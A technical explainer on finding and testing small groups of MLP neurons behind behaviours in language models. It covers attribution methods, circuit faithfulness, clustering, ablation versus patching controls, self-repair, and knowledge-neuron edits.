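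$$\mathrm{IG}(v) = \Delta v \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\Big|_{v(x') + \alpha \Delta v}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the result is $3 \times \tfrac13 = 1$, which is correct. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a limited number of steps. Ten equally spaced steps give 0.9 here and require ten backward passes.

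Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, proposed a method that needs only one backward pass. It computes gradients as if the model's nonlinear parts were constants, fixed at the values they have on the current input. How this works is easiest to see in a Llama neuron, which multiplies two readings of the residual stream $x$:

$$h = (g \cdot x)\,\sigma(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x).$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two input rows, and $\sigma$ is a smooth switch between 0 and 1. RelP freezes the value of $\sigma$. It also freezes the attention weights and the divisor in each rescaling step. The backward pass then treats everything as linear except the product of the two readings, which would count each contribution twice. If the readings are 2 and 3, for example, $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88 and the activation is 5.3, but multiplying the input by the gradient gives 10.6. RelP therefore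 halves the gradient at each such product. Without this *half rule*, a contribution that passed through five MLP layers would count 32 times over. The score for a neuron is

$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}.$$

In the flat-curve example, freezing keeps the ratio of output to input at $\tfrac13$, so the score is $3 \times \tfrac13 = 1$, which is again correct. RelP is still an approximation, though. If the activation on the altered text were 1.5 instead of 0, the real effect would be 0, but RelP would give 0.5.

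Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared these estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of sentences like "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Mary". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. They summed the scores over all the coordinates of each output, so the result doesn't show how accurate RelP is for single neurons.

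### Faithfulness and completeness

Because attributions are only estimates, researchers check the neurons they select by ablating things in the original model. Let $C$ be the selected set, or *circuit*. To test whether it is enough, they set all the other units to their average activations over a dataset and measure $m$ again, which gives $m(C)$. They also measure $m(\overline{C})$, with only the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$, with every unit ablated. If $m(M)$ is the value for the intact model, then

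$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over test sentences. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, since nothing should be left of the behaviour once the circuit is gone.

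Suppose the intact model prefers the right verb by 5 points and the fully ablated model prefers it by 1. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is $3.8/4 = 0.95$. If the model without the circuit gives 1.2, the completeness is $0.2/4 = 0.05$. If the completeness were 0.9 instead, the rest of the model would also be enough for the behaviour, so the circuit could hardly be the only place where the behaviour is.

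The formulas average over sentences before dividing, so a preference that the circuit exaggerates on some sentences can offset a preference that is too weak on others. A score near 1 means the average preference is about right, but the circuit may still be wrong on individual sentences.

### About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used an existing benchmark that covers four kinds of sentence and pairs each sentence with a version that switches the subject between singular and plural.

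| Sentence so far | Verb | Altered sentence | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each kind, they computed attributions on 300 pairs, kept the units with the highest attributions and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. The measure $m$ was the score of the right verb form minus that of the other form.

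With integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of the coordinates of MLP outputs, even though an MLP layer computes its output directly from its neurons' activations. Earlier comparisons that used MLP outputs as their "neurons" therefore made neurons look much worse than they are. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do better because they have a privileged basis, as the 2021 framework would predict.

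RelP reduced the number further, to about 200 neurons for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neuron circuits were then about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. The advantage of neurons over MLP outputs also held in two Gemma 2 models, and in Llama when the researchers computed attributions with zero as the reference activation instead of using the altered sentences.

RelP's advantage over other gradient methods is less consistent for larger components. Arora and colleagues also tested it on a benchmark for circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, where lower scores are better and random circuits score 0.74. RelP averaged 0.08, the same as a simpler gradient method.

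The figure of 200 counts a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of different neurons can be smaller. In the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", for example, neuron 12056 of layer 19 appears at three positions. The figure also includes only MLP neurons. The attention heads keep working during the test and can still carry information from "secretaries" to the end of the sentence. The test covers a choice between two forms of one verb, which is a small part of what the model computes at that point.

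The neurons in such a circuit do different things. At "secretaries" and "near", Arora and colleagues mostly found neurons in the middle layers that represent whether the noun is singular or plural. At "cars", where the model has to predict the verb, they found neurons in very late layers that represent whether the verb is singular or plural. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages.

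An explanation that includes the connections between neurons needs many more parts than one that only lists the neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and ranked the connections between them. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. That is too many for anyone to follow in a diagram, whereas a person could read descriptions of 200 neurons in an afternoon.

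### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement is a fairly simple grammatical choice, but the same researchers also looked for the neurons behind a two-step answer, using 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could answer by recalling Texas and then its capital. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had found evidence of these two steps in Claude, using learned features instead of neurons.

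For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues traced the five highest token scores back through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total of those scores. They then read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons, picked 23 that looked especially meaningful and sorted them by hand into six clusters.

| Cluster | Neurons | What they respond to, or where they are |
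|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Includes neurons for "capital" in English, "capital" in several languages, and Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Includes neurons for "state" in English, "state" in several languages, and statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | One mainly for Houston, one for various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | One in layer 6, one in layer 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | All have "capital" in their descriptions |
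| Say Austin | 3 | One for words ending in "un", and two in the last layer |

The researchers tested each cluster by *steering* it, which means multiplying the activations of all its neurons by a number $\alpha$. They chose one value between −4 and 4 for each cluster. Steering changed the model's top answer for every cluster except "state", and the changes matched the clusters' labels. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" cluster, the model named the capitals of other states.

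They then varied the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23, the "say a capital" neuron with the highest attribution, between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions. Varying this one neuron was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most cases. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single neuron carries only a fragment of a behaviour. The neuron seems to control what kind of answer the model gives, while other neurons determine which state the answer is about.

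### What the hand-picked circuit leaves uncertain

The 23 neurons are only 9% of the 257, and the researchers knew which six groups the earlier study had found. Someone looking for a "Texas" group among that many descriptions has a good chance of finding a couple of neurons that fit. The researchers had also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. Steering is a useful check on the selection, because a cluster with the wrong label probably wouldn't change the answer in the expected way. But it tests whether each cluster can influence the answer at a strength chosen for that cluster, which is easier than showing that the 23 neurons are enough without the other 234.

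The "state" cluster may have failed because its neurons are irrelevant or because others compensate for them, and the same two explanations apply when an ablation changes nothing. The six neurons may also have little in common apart from their descriptions.

The descriptions are another source of error. A language model wrote 20 candidates for each neuron, and a second model tried to predict the neuron's activations from each one. The candidate that gave the best predictions became the description, but it can still be poor. For example, the description for the negative activations of neuron 12056 in layer 19 begins "direct references to objects or concepts". Arora and colleagues looked directly at the examples and found that the neuron responds to plural subjects in English, such as "they", which explains much better why it belongs in a circuit for agreement.

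A description of what activates a neuron can also leave out what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in the same Llama model that promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Anyone who looked only at the inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic, and its automatic description doesn't mention "John".

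### Letting a program group the neurons

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated both the grouping and the describing. For each prompt, their system lists how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to the score of each likely next token. It groups neurons together if both lists are similar.

The researchers compare lists by the cosine of the angle between them, replace negative values with zero, and combine the similarity of inputs $s_{in}$ and of outputs $s_{out}$ with a harmonic mean:

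$$s = \frac{2\, s_{in}\, s_{out}}{s_{in} + s_{out}}.$$

If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. If their effects on the output are opposite, the harmonic mean is 0. Arora and colleagues often observed neurons that respond to the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions. Grouping by correlation would tend to put such neurons together, and their effects would then partly cancel out when the cluster was steered. When the researchers joined the two lists end to end and used standard clustering methods, with 64 clusters, 10 to 23% of the pairs within clusters had entirely opposite effects, compared with almost none when they used the harmonic mean.

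ADAG averages the similarities over prompts, treats the averages as the strengths of links in a network, and divides the network where the links are weak. The researchers have to choose the number of clusters. The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are, on a scale from −1 to 1. With 64 clusters on the capitals questions, it was only 0.19, so the boundaries between these clusters are far from sharp.

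One language model then writes descriptions of each cluster's inputs and outputs, and another tries to predict the original numbers from them. On the eight clusters that people had made for the Texas circuit, predictions from machine-written descriptions of inputs had an average correlation of 0.77 with the original numbers, compared with 0.78 for a human expert's descriptions. For outputs, the correlation was 0.81 with machine-written descriptions and 0.65 with the expert's. The expert may have had more trouble with outputs because the output lists include many words that never appear in the text.

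On the Dallas question, the intact model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Arora and colleagues tested the effect of removing each of 25 clusters. Removing "capital city first token" changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Removing "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The other 23 removals left "Austin" between 87.9% and 98.4%. So only a few of the clusters the automatic method found had much effect when removed one at a time.

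In the same test on a question about Georgia, the model ranked "Georgia" above the correct answer, "Atlanta", after 19 of 20 removals. The exception was the removal of a cluster labelled "state name bias", which put "Atlanta" first.

The cluster labels aren't always consistent. The paper calls one cluster "western state capitals" in one place and "Montana capitals" in another, and it calls a second cluster both "not[western southern capitals]" and "not[Arkansas Wisconsin]". The labels suggest roughly what a cluster is about, but a researcher looking for the concept "Montana" shouldn't assume it is located in the first cluster.

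Arora and colleagues also used ADAG on a behaviour with no known circuit. With one prompt about leftover pills, written in an irritated tone, Llama gave dangerous medical advice in 28% of 50 answers. Switching off a cluster of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share to 88%. Doubling the activations of another cluster, of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous", raised it to 90%. Small groups of neurons therefore had a very large effect on a high-level behaviour. But switching off the first cluster also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. A third cluster, labelled "unsafe pill advice framing", produced more harmful answers both when it was switched off and when its activations were doubled, which its label does not suggest.

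An even simpler method doesn't use the attribution lists. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model short descriptions of the units in a circuit and asked it to sort them into groups, a job that can take a researcher one to two hours. They worked mainly with transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, so the groups contributed to the answer. However, the model doing the sorting also saw the question, which could have led it to look for a "Texas" group. On arithmetic, where the expected groups are less obvious from the question, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that other researchers had found.

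### Searching without a chosen task

Researchers found all of these circuits by first choosing a task. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched for groups of neurons that recur across 10 million varied prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, they found the five neurons in each layer with the largest attributions for the predicted token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then divided the resulting network into groups with a community-detection algorithm.

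They then tested the groups on new prompts. Removing a group had to change the model's prediction substantially. Keeping the group but removing nearly all other neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction almost unchanged. Removing nearly all the neurons in those layers had to change the prediction, since otherwise any group would pass the second test.

One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", the model's top word had an average probability of 0.57. Removing the six neurons changed that probability by 0.42 on average, while removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. Four other neurons in these layers are among the most important on more than 20% of all prompts. When the researchers kept those four and the original six but removed the layers'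 other 86,006 neurons, the average change was only 0.08. Other groups handle the choice between "is" and "are" after "there" (9 neurons), addition (8) and multiplication (42).

Shilov and colleagues also compared the two ways of finding groups more directly than the other studies covered here. In a smaller run, they repeated the search with different methods of picking the five neurons per layer.

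| How neurons were picked | Prompts with at least one layer explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient only | 6.3% |
| Activation only (three versions) | 2.5–2.7% |
| Groups from the first method, with neurons shuffled between them | 2.9% |

Groups of neurons that are strongly active together did no better than shuffled groups. The neurons were grouped by how often they appeared together among the most active neurons, not by Pearson correlation, which might do somewhat better. Still, this is good evidence that activity alone is a poor guide to which neurons work together.

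In the full search, groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least 12 layers for 3.3%. The remaining prompts may depend on larger groups, or the search may have missed small ones. For example, it covered only the last token position, so it couldn't find groups that work across several positions.

The groups also tend to produce simple behaviours. A language model labelled 42.3% of them as completing common phrases such as "each other", and only 3.7% as retrieving facts, copying names or doing calculations. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if high-level behaviours were the ones with clear groups of neurons.

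### How many neurons does a whole prediction need?

A circuit for agreement only has to reproduce the difference between two scores. Reproducing the model's full prediction takes many more neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using a mixture-of-experts model from the Qwen family. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that they kept only the most active neurons in each layer for each token. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%.

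inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token was about twenty times as high. Whether neurons become "sparser" with scale therefore depends on whether one counts the share or the number, and someone who has to read the descriptions will care about the number. Both tests kept the most active neurons. Since Shilov and colleagues found activity to be a poor guide to importance, choosing neurons by attribution might bring these numbers down.

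Single facts fall somewhere in between. Shone and Dunlap report that a model usually keeps answering a factual question correctly until they alter many neurons. Most of these neurons represent something related to the fact, so a person can often work out from them how the model recalls it, even though no single neuron stores the fact.

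## Is the group that an experiment finds the only one that would do?

A search for the neurons behind a behaviour may list some that are unnecessary and leave out others that could produce the same behaviour. If some listed neurons are unnecessary, the concept occupies fewer neurons than the list contains. If other neurons can take over, removing the listed ones won't remove the concept.

### Eighteen neurons and a riddle

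In October 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published a demonstration that raises both problems. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, is given a two-step riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, and correctly answers "Scar", the villain. Tracing this answer back through the model led to a group of 18 neurons related to the film. With the group removed, the model instead answers "Simba", the hero. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that the probability of "Scar" was 0.24 with this group removed and 0.91 with 18 random neurons from the same layers removed.

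The demonstration illustrates Cammarata's broader argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one understandable job and that researchers gave up on them too early. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks many apparently unrelated jobs grew out of each other during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

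Cammarata also rejects superposition as the explanation for the confusing late layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of mixing unrelated ones as the 2022 toy networks did. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. The essay's percentages also depend on how far one looks into a neuron's weak activations, which Shabalin and Piotrowski found harder to explain than the strong ones. Even if the 90% figure is right, it describes individual neurons, so an answer could still depend on dozens of clear neurons together, or any few of them might be enough to produce it.

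The random control in the demonstration rules out the possibility that removing any 18 neurons from those layers would spoil the answer. It doesn't show whether removing 17 would have been enough, or 4, or whether 18 different neurons chosen with equal care would have had the same effect. Yavuz notes that Goodfire's public write-up doesn't report how the researchers chose the size of the group, exactly how they removed the neurons, or what effect removing smaller groups would have.

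Yavuz, an engineer at a Turkish software company, didn't have enough memory to run the 32-billion-parameter model and instead studied groups of 12 neurons in four small ones. Twelve neurons have only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so it was possible to test every one. (Eighteen neurons have 262,144.)

### Removing a neuron can mean several things

A neuron always has some activation, so an experimenter who "removes" it has to choose a replacement value. Yavuz compared four choices.

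| Intervention | Replacement value | What a large effect suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | The model relies on the neuron's output, which may be the same on every prompt |
| Mean ablation | The neuron's average over other prompts | The model relies on how this prompt differs from the average |
| Resampling | The neuron's value on another prompt | The model relies on something that differs between the two prompts |
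| Patching | Its value on a prompt chosen for its content | As for resampling; if the output moves towards the other prompt's answer, the neuron may help to carry that answer |

Suppose a neuron adds its activation to the score of the right answer, and that its activation is 2.6 on a question about France, 2.4 on one about Italy, and 2.5 on average over many questions. On the France question, zeroing the activation lowers the score by 2.6. Replacing the activation with its average (mean ablation) lowers the score by 0.1, and replacing it with the activation from the Italy question (resampling) lowers the score by 0.2. If the neuron were active only on questions about France, all three interventions would lower the score by about 2.6.

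### A group that passes the usual tests

Something like this happened when Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) ten questions about capital cities. The model chose between two lettered options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the *margin*, the score of the right letter minus the score of the wrong one, and made all changes at the last token of the prompt.

Yavuz measured the effect of zeroing each neuron in two of the layers. The 12 candidates were the six with the largest measured effects and the next six according to a gradient estimate. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effect of zeroing a subset was almost exactly the sum of the effects of zeroing its neurons separately ($R^2 = 0.99$), and zeroing the same 12 neurons cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions. Many researchers would take this as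 good evidence for a group of capital-city neurons.

But when Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin typically changed by 1% or less. This was true whether or not the other question had the same correct letter, so the neurons didn't seem to encode the correct letter either. Their activations were almost constant across questions, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12 from the average on other questions. Zeroing therefore changed a neuron's activation about 20 times as much as changing the question did.

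An earlier clue was that neuron 692 in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the two options. There is no reason to expect a neuron that carried "Paris" to have the largest effect on a question about Sweden. Transfer to new questions normally counts in favour of a group, but here it was a sign that the group did something generic.

The neurons might supply a constant that later layers rely on. They might also carry something that all the questions share, such as the fact that the answer should be a letter. Resampling from other capital questions couldn't detect this shared information, because the replacement values would carry it too. Resampling only tests for content that differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what it can rule out.

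### From Scar to Simba in three small models

To match the riddle more closely, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, a model has to get from the film to Simba, which Yavuz calls the *bridge*, and then from Simba to Scar. Other questions go from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, or from the *Mona Lisa* to Leonardo to Italy.

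Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters knew nearly every individual step, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 full questions correctly. When wrong, they typically gave the bridge, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. So such models are prone to answer "Simba" anyway. Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 questions that each model could answer by a reasonable margin.

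For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer *flips* if the model then scores the bridge higher than the right answer.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips with the 12 selected neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Generated answer begins with the bridge | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
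| Flips with 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips the answer, for each question that flips | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Flipping an answer never required patching all 12 neurons. For *The Lion King*, the smallest subsets that flipped the answer had 4, 8 and 7 neurons in the three models. In 8 of the 28 cases where the answer flipped, patching one neuron was enough, so a group's large effect can come from a single neuron.

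These neurons passed the content test better than the capital-city group did. Patching raised the bridge's score by a median of 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7. Zeroing a separately chosen group lowered the right answer's score more, by 5.4, but raised the bridge's by only 2.7. Patching therefore seems to push the model towards Simba as well as away from Scar. But some of the effect is disruption. When Yavuz patched in activations from a different two-step question, with no Simba in it, the margin still fell by a median of 85 to 92% of its original size.

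The groups also worked on rephrasings of the question for which Yavuz had selected them. Subsets with a large effect on one phrasing nearly always had a large effect on the others, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. But on the other two-step questions, patching the same neurons from the matching first step cut the margin by a median of only 9 to 18%, compared with 152 to 189% on the original question.

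So these aren't general neurons for "take the second step". The "say a capital" neuron that Arora and colleagues found worked on most of their 50 questions, but those all asked for a state capital, whereas Yavuz's questions cover topics from oceans to the first name of Apple's co-founder.

### Why two separate groups can both be enough

In the last row of the table, changing either group is enough to spoil the answer. This is evidence against the model storing the route to Scar twice, because if each group could produce the answer alone, disabling one would leave the answer intact.

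Simple addition explains most of this. Suppose the margin is 3.5 and patching any one of 12 neurons lowers it by 1. Patching any four then flips the answer, so there are 495 sufficient groups of four, and the 12 neurons can be split into three such groups. If the margin is 7.5, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. The two cases differ only in the model's confidence, since the neurons do the same thing in both.

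Yavuz's measurements roughly fit this picture. The sum of single-neuron effects, scaled down somewhat, explained 84 to 90% of the variation between subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had a joint effect clearly different from the sum. Disjoint sufficient subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. A margin of 4 means that the right answer's first token is about 55 times as likely as the bridge's. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at results from one of the models and calls the comparison exploratory. The low-margin and high-margin questions also differ in subject, so the model's confidence may not be the only cause of the difference.

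Additivity is some evidence against a code in which neurons mean something only in combination, since such a code should produce strong interactions. But the selection method favours neurons that matter individually, so it could easily miss those that work only together.

The experiments don't test Goodfire's own result, because they used different neurons, a different intervention and models about 20 to 50 times smaller. They covered at most 11 questions per model, with one random comparison group per question, and did not test computation at earlier token positions. Yavuz also did not check the disjoint subsets by having the model write out its answer. The four sufficient four-neuron subsets for *The Lion King* that Yavuz did check this way, in Qwen3-1.7B, all contained the same two neurons.

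A few neurons are not always enough to change an answer. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model that recalls facts through several paths. A few may have been enough in Yavuz's small models partly because those models could barely do the two-step task, and patching supplied them with a specific wrong answer.

### When other parts take over

When an ablation removes a neuron's contribution from the residual stream, later layers may also activate differently and make up for the loss. This is called *self-repair*.

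In a made-up example, neuron A has an activation of 3 and neuron B, in a later layer, has an activation of $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - A)$. Each adds its activation to the margin, so the intact model has a margin of 3, all of it from A.

| Neurons removed | A | B | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Removing one neuron at a time makes A look like a minor contributor and B look useless, even though together they account for the whole margin. Testing B in a model that has already lost A can cause the opposite error. Removing B then lowers the margin by 2 points, which makes B look important, although removing it from the intact model has no effect.

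The interaction between two neurons, as Yavuz defines it, is the loss from removing both minus the two separate losses:

$$I(A,B) = \Delta(\{A,B\}) - \Delta(\{A\}) - \Delta(\{B\}) = 3 - 1 - 0 = 2.$$

Self-repair should produce a positive interaction like this. In the two-step experiments, subsets typically had somewhat less effect than the sum of their neurons' individual effects, so the groups showed little sign of self-repair within them. Other neurons in the model may still have compensated, and a neuron with a good backup would have looked weak on its own and might never have entered the 12. A gradient estimate can help find such neurons. In the example, it gives A the full 3 points because B stays at zero when A changes only slightly.

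Yavuz reviews two cases of self-repair in real models. Wang and colleagues studied the sentences about John and Mary in GPT-2 small and found backup attention heads that take over when the main heads for the task are ablated. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described the *Hydra effect*, in which later layers compensate for an ablated earlier one. Both cases involve components larger than single neurons, so we can't tell from them how often one neuron stands in for another.

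Self-repair is one possible reason that ablating single neurons for facts about people had so little effect in the Pythia models. Keeping the later layers at their original activations during the ablation would help test this by preventing them from reacting.

### Circuits that barely overlap

Even without any damage to the model, researchers can arrive at several explanations that fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used small networks and toy tasks so that they could list every candidate explanation and test it. They found more than one valid answer at each stage:

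- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour with no errors.
- A single circuit had several valid interpretations.
- Several algorithms matched the network's internal steps perfectly. (The test swaps some activations between two inputs and checks that the output changes just as it would if one swapped the corresponding variable in the algorithm.)
- A single algorithm matched several different subspaces of the network's activations.

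Two different algorithms can produce the same outputs. To check that exactly one of two switches is on, a network could compute "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These always give the same result but use different intermediate concepts, so a researcher would expect to find "both are on" only in the first. Méloux and colleagues report that tests on a network's internal activations don't always show which algorithm it uses either.

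Their networks were tiny, but similar results now exist for language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) dispute the common assumption that each function has a single, or nearly single, mechanism with a special place in the network. They found two circuits that both perform the John-and-Mary task with perfect accuracy. Only 4.1% of the parts in either circuit are in both. If each circuit had 100 parts, they would share about eight.

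The circuit that a search finds can also depend on the example sentences. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different inputs for the same task produced structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The paper calls this "phantom specialization", because someone who found one circuit for each kind of input might wrongly conclude that the model handles each kind separately.

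*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The paper examines how much an explanation depends on choices that a competent analyst could defend. It cites Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant details of the ablation. Yavuz's capital-city neurons are an extreme case, since they matter a good deal when ablation replaces their values with zero but hardly at all when it uses an average.

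The disagreement affects what an analyst can conclude from finding one circuit. If two circuits are interchangeable, either is a reasonable account of how the model *could* produce the behaviour, though removing one may leave the other working. If they aren't, they lead to different predictions about new cases, and an analyst who has found only one won't know which predictions to trust. Most of this work is about circuits in general rather than groups of neurons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether circuits made of learned features have the same problem.

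### What a claim about a group of neurons needs

Yavuz recommends that anyone who presents a group of neurons also report a content-matched control, the sizes of the subsets that are enough, and the margin before the intervention. For the riddle about the Pride Lands, one such control would be to replace the 18 activations with their values from a riddle of the same form about another film. If the model still answered "Scar", the neurons would probably be doing something needed to answer both riddles. If it didn't, a second replacement, with values from a differently worded riddle about *The Lion King*, would test whether any new values disrupt the answer.

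The random control could also be stronger. Comparing the selected group with a hundred random groups instead of one would show how unusual it is. The random groups should come from the same layers as the selected group and get the same intervention. Including neurons that are as active as the selected ones would also help, because zeroing a highly active neuron changes the residual stream more than zeroing a less active one.

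Testing subsets of the group shows which neurons matter. With 18 neurons, testing all 262,144 subsets may take too much compute in a large model, but a random sample of subsets of each size would give a fair estimate. Interpreting the result also requires knowing the original margin between the model's first answer and the one it flips to, since flipping the answer with four neurons is much weaker evidence when that margin is small.

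To claim that the neurons are *enough* for the answer, a researcher also needs to test faithfulness by keeping the group and replacing the other neurons. The researcher should then test the same group, without reselecting it, on rephrasings and on different questions. The group shouldn't be labelled "Lion King neurons" if it works on only one riddle or on every riddle.

Before claiming that a group is the only one that would do, a researcher has to look for others. One way is to repeat the search with different example prompts and another reasonable attribution method, and report how much the resulting groups overlap. Another is to ablate the first group and search again in the ablated model, where any backup should now be active. This second search matters even more for anyone who wants to delete a concept, including by a lasting edit to the weights, because a backup that was inactive during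 the first search could restore the concept afterwards.

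## What happens when a concept is edited through single neurons?

Since 2021, researchers have tried to rewrite facts in language models by changing a few neurons. Facts make good test cases because the old and new answers are easy to state. A lasting edit is a harder test than changing some activations on a single prompt, because the new answer has to appear however someone phrases the question, and the rest of the model has to keep working.

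### Four neurons for the capital of Ireland

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, which fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. For example, it should complete "The capital of Ireland is ___" with "Dublin". The version they used has 12 blocks with 3,072 MLP neurons each. They looked for *knowledge neurons*, which are MLP neurons that express a particular fact at the blank.

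They scored each neuron with integrated gradients, using zero as the reference activation and the probability of the right answer as the output. Because only one neuron varies at a time, the score equals the probability lost by zeroing that neuron alone. A neuron would therefore score low if other components compensate for its loss (self-repair), even if it normally contributes a lot.

A neuron can also score highly for reasons unrelated to the fact, such as the grammar of the sentence. Dai and colleagues therefore used about nine wordings per relation. For each wording, they selected the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score, then kept only those selected for most of the wordings. They adjusted the share of wordings required until the average was between two and five neurons per fact. The final average was 4.13, but the procedure more or less guarantees a number like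 that, so it's weak evidence about how many neurons BERT uses for a fact.

The chosen neurons were fairly specific. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts of different kinds shared only 0.09. Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen for high activation instead of high attribution had almost no effect.

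A 29% reduction in probability is often too small to change the answer. If "Dublin" starts at 0.6, it falls to 0.43, which is still well above another answer at 0.1.

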